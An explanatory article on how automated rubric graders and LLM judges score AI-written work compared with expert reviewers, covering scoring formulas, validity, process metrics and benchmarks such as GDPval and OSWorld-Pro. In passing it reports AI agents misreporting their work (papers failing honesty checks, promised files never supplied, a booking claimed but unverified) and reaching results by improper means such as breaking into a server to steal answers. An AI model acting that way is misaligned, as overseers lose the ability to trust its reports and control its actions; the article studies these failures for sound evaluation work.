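# How Expert Reviewers and Automated Rubrics Judge AI-Written Work

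## What automated graders, rubrics and constructs are

An automated grader is a system that scores work without a human. When the work is a report, a briefing or an analysis, the grader is usually a large language model applying a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. AI developers use these graders to compare systems, catch faults before release and supply the reward signal in training. The graders' scores do not always match those of subject experts.

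Suppose a town council asks an AI system for a briefing on flood risk. A hydrologist who reads it finds the figures right and the main uncertainty plainly stated, and would pass it to the councillors as it stands. An automated grader, correctly applying its rubric, gives the same briefing half marks because it runs to 1,400 words and contains several phrases common in machine-written text.

### From rubric to score

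OpenAI's developer documentation describes a model grader as a separate model, prompted to grade another model's output. This judge model receives the task, the finished work and the rubric. Some graders also give it a reference answer, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes, and some return an explanation or suggestions along with the score.

The judge model then checks the text against each criterion. *RuACT* (2026), a paper on training language models with rubrics, prints a typical prompt. The judge model labels each criterion "present" or "not present", and a criterion with several parts counts as present only if the text meets all of them. The judge model receives the final answer but not the hidden reasoning, competing answers or criterion weights. If there is no usable final answer, every criterion fails.

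The points come in afterwards. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write the usual rule as a formula. If criterion *i* carries *pᵢ* points, and *mᵢ* is 1 when the judge model finds it met and 0 when it does not, then

score = (sum of *pᵢ* × *mᵢ* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive *pᵢ*)

Criteria with negative points describe faults, so meeting one lowers the score. For the flood briefing the sum might look like this:

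| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct estimate of flood frequency | 5 | yes | 5 |
| States how uncertain the estimate is | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Stays under 900 words | 4 | no | 0 |
| Avoids phrases typical of machine writing | 4 | no | 0 |
| Recommends spending without evidence | −6 | no | 0 |

The briefing scores 8 of 16 possible points, or 0.5. If it had also recommended a levee without evidence, it would have scored 2 out of 16.

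Adding up points in this way assumes that each criterion contributes independently, but Dhole and colleagues object that real judgments often have prerequisites and overrides. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, good marks on other criteria should not make up for recommending amoxicillin without a caveat. The psychologist Samuel Messick raised a similar worry about school tests in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), using the example of a total score that lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others.

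Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and technical tasks. In each rubric's worst case, a response that failed one essential criterion but met all the others could keep, on average, 95 percent of the score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare weights with importance, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. A panel of expert personas simulated by a language model decided which criteria were essential, so working professionals might rank some of them differently.

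Other graders give an overall rating without calculating it from the individual criteria. In a design printed in *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judge model receives an unweighted list of criteria and returns one rating from 1 to 5. Educational researchers call a rubric analytic if it scores each criterion separately and holistic if it yields a single verdict. Aich and colleagues note that holistic rubrics are faster to apply but less informative. A council that saw only a 3 for its briefing could not tell whether the grader had objected to the hydrology or the word count.

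An itemised score is easier to inspect, but it still depends on how the judge model interprets each line. For example, the criterion "Does not overstate certainty" is easy to read but does not specify how much certainty is too much.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

The grader in the flood case used pointwise grading, which means it scored one text without comparing it to another. In pairwise grading, the judge model receives two texts written for the same task and picks the better one, or sometimes rates them as tied.

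The choice of format can change the result. Landesberg (2026) tested both formats on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge model. Separate scores on a scale of 0 to 100 produced ties in 59.8 percent of pairs, largely because the judge model used only about 20 different values. Direct comparison produced ties in 3.9 percent. With ties counted as half right, agreement with the reference labels was 60.5 percent for separate scores and 80.6 percent for direct comparison. The judge model could evidently detect many differences that did not appear in its separate scores.

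A forced choice can also exaggerate a small difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of good answers that were deliberately close in quality. When the models scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the scores within a pair differed on average by 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model significantly favoured one set of answers overall. When asked to compare the answers, both models still regularly picked winners. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports no significant difference between the formats for replies to hateful posts. Pairwise grading seems most useful for choosing between drafts, but it cannot establish whether either is good enough to send, which is what the council needs to know.

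### What the score is supposed to measure

Judging the quality of a briefing takes more interpretation than counting its words. Psychologists long ago faced the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which no one can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) used the word construct for "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The paper's method applies whenever there is no fully adequate standard to check a test against. Messick extended the idea of a score beyond people to objects, including the quality of artistic products, so a briefing can also have constructs, such as the soundness of its analysis or its usefulness to a councillor.

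*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to machine learning. It contrasts height, which a tape measure captures fairly directly, with socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from information such as income, education and occupation. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a concept into a measurement. Evaluators first narrow a broad concept, such as "a good briefing", to an explicit definition, here one that is correct on flood frequency, complete on the main risks, candid about uncertainty and clear to a lay reader. They then use the definition to build an instrument, which here consists of the rubric, the judge model and the rule for adding points. Applying the instrument produces the measurement, 0.5. Keeping the definition separate from the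 instrument lets a hydrologist dispute the definition without knowing anything about language models.

Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same score to the same work. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading that score as a measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach, borrowing from political science, shorten these to "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" In one of their examples, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching seldom changes that much in a year, so the swing casts doubt on the model.

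Judge models can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times, shuffling the order of the two answers. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority, and for 28 percent of the questions, more than a fifth did. The answers were closely matched, and verdicts would probably be steadier where quality differed more clearly. Repetition partly solves the problem. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time on average.

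Repeating the grading does not remove a consistent error. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity, and they add that research on language-model judges has concentrated on reliability. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent and useless. If the grader takes off eight points for length and phrasing every time it scores the flood briefing, fifty runs will consistently give 0.5.

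Validity also depends on what people conclude from the score. Messick treats it as a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. The council's 0.5 could be decent evidence about how well the briefing follows a press office's style guide but poor evidence about its hydrology. Wallach and colleagues therefore want users to re-examine validity whenever they take an instrument into a new setting, such as when they reuse a rubric made for another evaluation (an inherited rubric).

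### Leaving something out, letting something in

Messick named two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the assessment is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where the assessment is too broad and scores vary with something other than the construct. The flood rubric has both faults if its users treat the total as a measure of sound analysis. It has no criterion for whether the briefing covers the main risks, and half of its positive points are for length and phrasing. Messick thought every assessment had both faults to some degree, so the practical question is how serious they are.

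Irrelevant influences can push a score in either direction. Students who know their history but read poorly lose marks on a history exam written in difficult prose. A musician who happens to have practised the piece scores too high on a sight-reading test. A useful briefing may lose points for its length, while a weak one may gain them for tidy formatting. Chen and colleagues list length, bullet points, emphasis and the order of presentation among the surface properties known to sway judge models. Messick described this kind of variance as "reliable". It is hard to spot because it recurs on every run.

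A single badly chosen stand-in can produce both faults. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American healthcare providers use to pick patients for extra care. Many of these models treat high medical costs as a sign of high medical need. But costs also depend on access to care, so the measure misses need that never led to a bill and picks up differences in access. In one such model, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar past needs had very different past costs.

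Cronbach and Meehl warned that the criterion used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself, so checking the grader against an expert may not settle such matters. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They also point out that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted it over that sense because its readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. The hydrologist's praise is strong evidence about the briefing, but it doesn't define what a good briefing is, and she too may have been influenced by polished prose.

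People can also disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick observed that skill in explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the wider ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Chen and colleagues make the same point about register, the level of formality and technicality in a text. Changing the register should change a score for tone but not a score for well-calibrated claims. If the councillors have ten minutes to read the flood briefing before a vote, its length is part of its quality after all.

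### Product, process and style

Much of the disagreement between experts and graders comes from combining different kinds of measure in one total score. A product measure scores a property of the finished work, such as its factual accuracy or its coverage of important points. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes DRACO, a set of rubrics for research answers that consists largely of product measures. Its criteria cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth, citation quality, and presentation.

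A process measure scores how the work came about, typically by counting the tools an AI agent called or the tokens (small chunks of text that language models process) it used. The grader gets these counts from the trajectory, the record of the agent's actions. Style markers are surface features of wording or layout, such as stock phrases associated with machine authorship or heavy use of bullet points.

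All of them have proper uses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends tracking tokens and response time, which matter to anyone paying for a system or waiting for it. Process matters for more than cost in its example of a customer-service agent, which has to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. The refund looks the same in the database whether or not the agent made that check. Still, Anthropic finds it "often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find sound routes that the designers had not thought of. As for style, the customer-service rubric includes empathy, and the company built tests of concision for its coding assistant.

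A total meant to measure one quality becomes misleading when it includes points for another, and it can even rank a worse text above a better one. Length is especially easy to misread. The flood briefing's 1,400 words could burden busy councillors, slightly increase the computing bill, or reflect the padding that people associate with machine prose. The rubric line "stays under 900 words" would penalise all three equally, and a hydrologist checking the analysis might not care about any of them.

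## What expert reviewers look for in finished work

The hydrologist who approved the flood briefing had to decide whether the councillors could rely on it. Other experts make much the same judgment when a journal sends them a paper or a colleague sends them a help page. They usually reject work because of problems with accuracy, completeness, register or hedging, which is wording that limits how strongly or widely a writer asserts a claim. An outsider can spot some of these problems, but each category includes faults that only someone who knows the subject would notice.

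### Accuracy

A careful outsider can check whether the things a document mentions exist, but in software documentation this catches only a small share of the errors. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 292 documentation tasks from open-source projects and scored their edits against rubrics partly checked with the projects' maintainers. In an audit of 1,267 edits, 6.1 percent contained something invented, such as a command that does not exist, while 36.6 percent misdescribed something real, for example by giving the wrong default for a setting. A wrong default can go unnoticed for months, unlike an invented command, which fails as soon as someone types it.

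Some errors appear only when a reader puts two correct statements together. The documentation for OpenCost, a program that tracks cloud spending, told users to store a credential in one namespace (a separate compartment of a computing cluster) and then update the program in another. Both commands are valid, but the procedure fails because a program cannot load a credential stored in a different namespace. A person wrote those instructions, and the project accepted them. Liu and colleagues describe four accepted human edits with critical faults of this kind, so an expert's approval doesn't guarantee accuracy.

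The same goes for law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen American professors of contract law to compare short answers to questions that students bring to office hours. The professors did not know which answers came from their colleagues and which came from two Google AI systems. On average, they flagged 12.06 percent of their colleagues' answers and 3.53 percent of the AI answers as bad enough to hinder a student's learning. The colleagues had aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to do no research, so they would probably have done better with more time. Still, a first-year student would have had little reason to doubt most of the flagged answers.

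### Completeness

Omissions are harder to spot than errors because nothing on the page points to them. The most common fault in the documentation audit, found in 45.5 percent of edits, was a gap that would stop readers from finishing their task, such as a missing step or no advice on recovering from a failure. In 21.0 percent, the agent left out a prerequisite, such as a permission the reader would need.

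One task concerned Jujutsu, a program for tracking changes to code, which had gained a new data type for storing raw bytes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol described the type correctly but did not mention that converting the bytes to text fails if they are not valid in the standard text encoding. It also left one function's entry out of date. The edit scored 44.4 out of 100, though the page would have looked finished to someone who did not know the code.

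Experts also object to material readers do not need. In 87 of the 292 tasks, the right response was to leave the documentation alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited it anyway in 25 of the 35 such cases in the main test. Liu and colleagues argue that unnecessary details make useful guidance harder to find and take up the time of maintainers, who have to review and update every added paragraph. A checklist that rewards each extra fact would not account for these problems.

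### Hedging

Counting words such as "may" and "probably" gives a rough idea of how cautious a text sounds, but it takes an expert to tell whether the caution is in the right place. In one documentation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. This is true of new installations. Software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches. The agent explained the distinction further down, but its opening sentence gave some readers the wrong default. That sentence needed the specific qualifier "for new installations" rather than a general hedge such as "probably".

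Liu and colleagues found many claims like this one, in which an agent described behaviour as general when it holds only under narrow conditions. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar claim, which scientists corrected while helping to build a benchmark. An AI model had drafted instructions for a research task about a neural network that predicts molecular energies. It wrote that higher values of a quantity called R go with larger prediction errors, as a figure in the original paper shows. The scientists added that the figure shows this for a model trained to minimise a quantity that includes R. A non-expert who checked the figure would probably have accepted the original sentence.

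The right amount of hedging also depends on how settled the subject is. The law professors labelled 24 of their 40 questions as having a clear answer and seven as depending on a vague legal standard. A firm answer suits the 24 but could mislead a student on the seven. Salinas and colleagues measured confident tone and nuanced reasoning, and neither had a clear effect on which answers the professors preferred. Perhaps the professors cared whether the confidence was justified and paid little attention to how it sounded. However, the measures used only wording and syntax, so they may have missed an effect.

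### Register

Register has to suit the readers and what they are trying to do. In 19.9 percent of the audited documentation edits, the agent failed to establish who the information was for, why it mattered or when to use it. For instance, an edit for Strawberry, a programming library, correctly explained how to select an older version of a related standard, but did not mention that some users need this option to upgrade Strawberry while keeping other software that only works with the older version. The prose was competent, and a reader who had never faced that upgrade would not notice the omission.

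The law professors were asked which answer they would rather give a first-year student. They tended to prefer answers that scored lower on the Flesch reading-ease formula, which rewards short words and sentences, and answers with fewer question marks and fewer of the guiding phrases that teachers use to lead a student through a problem. Salinas and colleagues warn against treating these correlations as causes. One possible explanation for the lower reading-ease scores is that legal terms are long and students have to learn them. A rubric that used the Flesch formula to measure suitability for beginners would have favoured answers that these professors liked less.

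### What scientists said about follow-ups to their own papers

Lee and colleagues also directly checked how well a rubric covered experts' criticisms. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions each would have to meet to succeed. An AI model turned the conditions into rubrics, which the scientists edited before seeing any AI-written papers. AI agents then did the research and wrote the papers. None of the 135 papers in the main test met every condition, and most also failed checks on whether they honestly reported the work behind them.

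For the validation study, each original author received three of these papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The papers were anonymous and in random order. The scientist answered three questions about each:

1. Did it succeed in meeting the goal of the proposed follow-up?
2. What major weaknesses would you point out if you were reviewing it for a journal or conference?
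3. Is it anywhere near your original paper's standard of scientific quality or impact?

Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate criticisms and measured coverage and agreement. Coverage is the share of criticisms that at least one rubric item addresses. Agreement is the share of covered criticisms on which the automated grader reached the same verdict as the scientist. In the table, the first percentage is an average across papers, and the one in brackets is calculated from all the criticisms pooled together.

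| Question | Criticisms | Coverage | Agreement where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the proposed goal | 41 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 96.97% (93.98%) | 80.34% (83.20%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89.05% (75.34%) | 68.68% (63.64%) |

For the third question, on quality and impact, the pooled percentages imply that the rubrics covered 55 of the scientists' 73 criticisms and that the grader judged 35 of those 55 the same way. The grader therefore matched the scientists on 48 percent of these criticisms, compared with 78 percent for major weaknesses and all 41 for the proposed goal. Pooled coverage on the third question is also well below the average across papers, so the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms on papers that drew more of them.

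Both figures fall because the questions move away from what the rubrics were built to check. The first question is about conditions the scientists had stated in advance. For example, a new version of a method for modelling the forces between atoms had to match the old one's accuracy with at most half the training data. A scientist and a grader can both check that in a results table. A journal reviewer's objections are partly predictable, so the rubrics had items for most of them, but deciding whether an analysis is adequate takes more judgment. Quality and impact depend on how well a whole paper holds together, which is difficult to put into a list before the paper is written. One scientist complained that the papers did not "take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings", which no rubric item covered.

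Sometimes the grader missed a problem even though the rubric had an item that covered it. One agent wrote a follow-up paper on the same atomic-forces problem, proposing a new way to describe an atom's surroundings. Two rubric items covered whether published work supported the motivation for the method and how substantively the paper engaged with that work. The grader gave good marks on both with high confidence, citing comparisons with at least five existing methods across three sections. The paper would look well referenced to an outsider, as it evidently did to the grader. The scientist did not dispute that the comparisons were there, but objected that the paper summarised earlier work without saying how it "motivated the present work". Readers could learn what the other methods did without learning why the new one took the form it did.

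Lee and colleagues conclude that experts should keep making such judgments, and that the rubrics reliably check only the conditions a scientist sets. Even the perfect result on the first question calls for some caution. The same scientists set the conditions and edited the rubrics, so their agreement with the grader is partly agreement with themselves. No paper in the main test met every condition, so the test doesn't show whether the grader would recognise one that did. The study also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it cannot show how often the grader objected to something they would have considered fine.

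### How experts rank their criteria

Reviewers give some faults more weight than others. DoGBench sorts its criteria into four priority levels, P0 to P3. A single P0 fault is serious enough to send an edit back for revision. Typical examples are misstating what the product does, leaving out something the reader needs for the main task, giving an unsafe instruction and inventing a feature. Preferences about style or exact wording do not qualify. About a quarter of the criteria, 798 of 3,273, are P0.

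An edit with a P0 fault cannot score more than 60 out of 100, however well it does on everything else. The cap is one answer to Dhole and colleagues' objection to adding up points, because it keeps good marks for minor things from hiding a critical fault. Liu and colleagues set the figure of 60 as a policy choice and did not derive it from maintainers' decisions.

The maintainers had different priorities below P0. They disagreed about how much style mattered and whether documentation should be comprehensive or simple to follow. One wanted each page to stand on its own, while another wanted pages to introduce detail gradually. Liu and colleagues decided that no single weighting of the lower levels could suit them all, so they count every criterion equally in the score, apart from the P0 limit.

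The team also checked whether its automatically generated rubrics contained what maintainers cared about. Maintainers commented on AI-written edits without knowing which agent had produced them. A language model turned the comments into criteria, which the maintainers then corrected and approved. The generated rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 criteria, or 90.9 percent, but only 59.8 percent of the 361 generated criteria had a counterpart in the maintainers' rubrics. More than half of the unmatched ones were routine checks that reviewers often leave unsaid, such as whether the formatting follows the project's conventions.

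A generated rubric can therefore include nearly everything an expert would raise but dilute it with points the expert would barely mention. In this case the dilution had a limited effect. When the team scored the same edits with both kinds of rubric, 85.0 percent of the rankings within a task matched. Experts who later saw the generated criteria often agreed with points they had not thought of. Only one maintainer reviewed each task, so the comparison does not measure how much two maintainers of the same project would agree.

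The law professors worked without a detailed rubric. Their instructions mentioned clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but left the final choice to their overall judgment. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. When the choice was between an AI answer and a colleague's, they preferred the AI answer about three times in four. They could explain a choice in a comment box but were asked to do so sparingly, so most of the evidence about what they valued comes from the choices themselves.

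Among the surface features, length best predicted which answer won. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning that it would have had at equal length. All the answers were short, and the AI systems had instructions to stay close to the length of the professors' own answers. The AI answers still won more often than their length and other surface features predicted. Salinas and colleagues take this as a sign that the professors were responding at least partly to content. That is plausible, but an unmeasured stylistic feature could produce the same result.

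There is better evidence that the professors shared a standard. They agreed with one another more often than a shared preference for the AI answers would explain. Agreement was highest, at about 77 percent, on questions about the policy behind legal rules, which often have no single correct answer. It was about 65 percent on hypothetical cases. The professors apparently had similar ideas of what makes a good policy argument, even though no one had written them down.

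A language model could follow that standard too. Salinas and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-4 Maverick the three qualities from the professors' instructions and asked it to pick the better answer in each pair. They compared its choices with the majority view of the professors, leaving out one professor at a time. The model matched the majority as often as the most typical professor did, and more often than most of the others. This is a better result for automated grading than the scientists' third question would suggest, but the tasks were very different. The model chose between two answers of about 90 words, whereas the grader in the science study assessed the merit of a whole research paper. The sixteen professors were also volunteers from a pool of sixty, and leading law schools were overrepresented.

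### How much presentation counts

Experts care about appearance as well as substance. One of the scientists' edits to the rubrics in *Into the Unknown* added a question about whether the figures were readable and had properly labelled axes. The largest body of evidence comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Its tasks come from people with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same field compared unlabelled work by AI models and human experts, spending an average of more than an hour on each comparison. Besides correctness, the graders often considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance.

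These preferences affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the human expert's, and stood out for aesthetics such as slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy but finished behind it, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its layouts and avoid unnecessary words, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told it to check its work for correctness, so formatting may not account for the whole gain.

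Much of this formatting affected whether the work was usable, since a manager cannot use a slide if the text runs off the edge. Before the new prompt, over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The other three models in this analysis (Claude, Gemini and Grok) lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and did not supply it, or ignored the data they had received.

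Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other experts to review the GPT-5 work that had lost. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29 percent of the time and better than the human version 23 percent of the time. Many of the original decisions were therefore between two usable pieces of work, where presentation can matter most. That would also fit the maintainers' reviews, in which style was never a critical fault but mattered to some reviewers once an edit was sound.

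The last of those figures is also a reminder of how often professionals disagree. GDPval measures agreement by giving each verdict a number: 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts *H* and *A* on the same work,

agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|

If one expert prefers the human's work and another calls it a tie, their agreement on that sample is 50 percent. Across all samples, agreement averaged 70.8 percent between two human experts and 65.7 percent between a human expert and OpenAI's automated grader. Both numbers are less impressive than they sound, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent. The more useful finding is that the automated grader's agreement with an expert was only about five points lower than a second expert's.

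The automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts about work from OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because language models tend to favour their own output. The researchers set aside 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for automated grading, some because they required internet access, and they still recommend comparison by human experts.

GDPval and the ways of grading it have changed since then. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) published *GDPval* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The benchmark now has an official rubric, and *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports rubric scores on 201 of the tasks instead of the rate of wins and ties. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks with their own rubrics, covering 36 more occupations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs another version in which AI models compete head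 to head. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first edition used a single judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The June 2026 edition places human experts' work at about 1,000 on an Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. The 65.7 percent figure is for OpenAI's 2025 grader, which compared whole deliverables, and does not establish the reliability of a different judge model or of a score that adds up rubric items.

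## How graders come to score the working process

The law professors, software maintainers and scientists judged finished work. Automated graders of AI agents can often use the trajectory as well. Some award points based on how many steps and tokens the agent used and how long it took, although a hydrologist reading the flood briefing would have no use for those figures.

### Why evaluators record steps, tokens and time

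An agent works over many turns, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If an agent opens the records for the wrong river at its second step, every figure in its flood briefing may be wrong, and reading the trajectory is the quickest way to find out why.

The counts also help a team track running costs. Anthropic suggests running each new version of an agent on a fixed set of tasks to see whether a change has made it slower, more expensive or more prone to errors. Its sample metrics include tokens, response time, turns and tool calls. Improving one can worsen another. An agent that reads a web page's underlying structure works quickly but uses many tokens, while one that works from screenshots is slower but uses fewer. Anthropic found the page structure more efficient for summarising a Wikipedia article, and screenshots more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon.

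A count, such as the number of turns an agent takes, can easily become part of the grade. Anthropic's sample test of a customer-service agent lists the number of turns among the metrics that the team tracks without grading, but it also includes a ten-turn limit among the graders. Depending on how the team combines its graders, an agent that solves the customer's problem in eleven turns could lose points or fail outright. This may be reasonable when a customer has to sit through every turn, but a councillor who receives a finished briefing doesn't sit through any of them.

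Some graders also check which tools the agent used. Anthropic's sample test of a coding agent requires it to read the relevant files, edit one and run the tests, though the company says most teams would rely on software tests and a rubric for code quality. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, agrees with Anthropic's advice to grade the result rather than the path. For complex tasks, it recommends loose checks of the outcome, which a judge model can carry out, instead of requiring a fixed sequence of tools.

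For agents that write research reports, Anthropic recommends checking whether the retrieved sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts and whether the sources are authoritative. A grader may need the trajectory to see which sources the agent retrieved, but these checks are about accuracy and completeness, which experts also care about. A grader can't do any of them by counting searches.

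### Scoring progress towards a goal

Process scoring is most useful when the evaluator wants to know where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An older benchmark, OSWorld, checks only the files or settings that remain at the end. An agent that fails at the first stage of a long task therefore gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth. Checking only the end result can also miss that an agent reached it by improper means, such as breaking into a server to steal the answers.

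OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks, with an average of about nine subgoals each. The agent must complete the subgoals in order, because each depends on the one before. For each step in a set of sample trajectories, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. The researchers then used a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to label new trajectories in the same way.

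The main score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. Wang and colleagues report efficiency separately, as these five of their 14 agents illustrate:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 67.1 | 67,070 | $5.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | 39,595 | $9.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60.2 | 41,377 | $0.51 |
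| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 42.2 | 125,871 | $5.51 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2% | 31.5 | 7,076 | $0.16 |

Qwen 3.6 27B took the fewest steps and used the fewest tokens of all 14 agents, but it completed the fewest tasks. A score based only on steps and tokens would have ranked it first. Cost is still useful when choosing between agents of similar ability. GPT-5.6 Luna completed almost as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol for about a nineteenth of the price.

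The step-by-step labels also show specific weaknesses. Only 39.0 percent of clicks by the agent Minimax M3 made progress towards a subgoal, compared with 92.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Minimax M3 often missed the button it was aiming for, and its developers can use this to decide what to fix. In another case, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck along the way, once spending 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Such extra steps increase the cost of computing time but don't necessarily make the resulting file worse.

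Judging a process can be harder than judging its result. Wang and colleagues compared the judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with human annotations using macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The model scored 94.3 out of 100 on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to an independent human reviewer's 97.6. It scored 74.7 on whether a step made progress, compared with the reviewer's 94.1, and 61.9 on whether a subgoal was feasible, compared with 91.6. The researchers suspect that the last two questions are more subjective. For example, if an agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, judges could reasonably disagree about whether it made progress.

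Such questions would probably be even harder to answer for writing. OSWorld-Pro leaves out tasks whose subgoals can be done in any order, but a writer may draft the conclusion first and rewrite the opening last. An hour spent on a paragraph that the writer later deletes may have been wasted or may have clarified the whole argument.

### Longer runs and better papers

Lee and colleagues tested whether working longer on a paper helps an agent produce a better one, using the 135 AI-written papers from *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents had each attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

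Researchers used Somers' D to compare each submission's running time and number of steps with the share of items it passed on two rubrics. One rubric covered the integrity of the work, such as whether the numbers matched the logs, and the other covered the scientist's requirements for the follow-up. Somers' D is the share of pairs in which the submission with the longer running time or more steps scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall tendency.

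| Comparison | Integrity items: D (95% interval) | Scientist's requirements: D (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, different agents on the same paper | −0.313 (−0.446 to −0.167) | −0.324 (−0.454 to −0.191) |
| Time, same agent on different papers | −0.023 (−0.201 to 0.181) | −0.056 (−0.261 to 0.136) |
| Steps, different agents on the same paper | −0.143 (−0.219 to −0.063) | −0.009 (−0.072 to 0.065) |
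| Steps, same agent on different papers | 0.016 (−0.151 to 0.183) | 0.008 (−0.169 to 0.194) |

When different agents worked on the same paper, the slower one tended to do worse. Without ties, a D of −0.324 would mean the longer run scored lower in about two-thirds of pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, ran for a median of 19.5 hours and passed 52 percent of the items on the scientists' requirements, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran for a median of 2.9 hours and passed 75 percent.

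The extra hours didn't necessarily make the papers worse. The agents differ in many ways besides speed, and the slowest were also among the weakest. A rubric that gave points for finishing quickly would have favoured the better agents here, but only because they happened to be fast.

Comparing an agent only with itself removes the differences between agents, and the relationship almost disappears. All four values are close to zero, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. However, these comparisons pair runs on different papers, and a difficult paper may take longer and still score lower, which could hide a benefit from the extra time. Measuring that benefit directly would require giving the same agent different amounts of time on the same paper. The scores also come from an automated grader, which matched the scientists' own reviews much better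 on their stated goals than on overall quality.

Step counts also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, because harnesses divide the work into steps differently. A grader that rewarded low step counts would therefore be partly scoring the harness. Kimi K3 recorded a median of 4,409 steps per paper, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 261 despite its long running time. In OSWorld-Pro, by contrast, Kimi K3 took relatively few steps, possibly because the software let it combine several actions in one. Lee and colleagues therefore treat comparisons of step counts between agents as descriptive only.

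### When a convincing account earns credit

A grader that reads the whole trajectory can still be misled, because the trajectory includes the agent's own account of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

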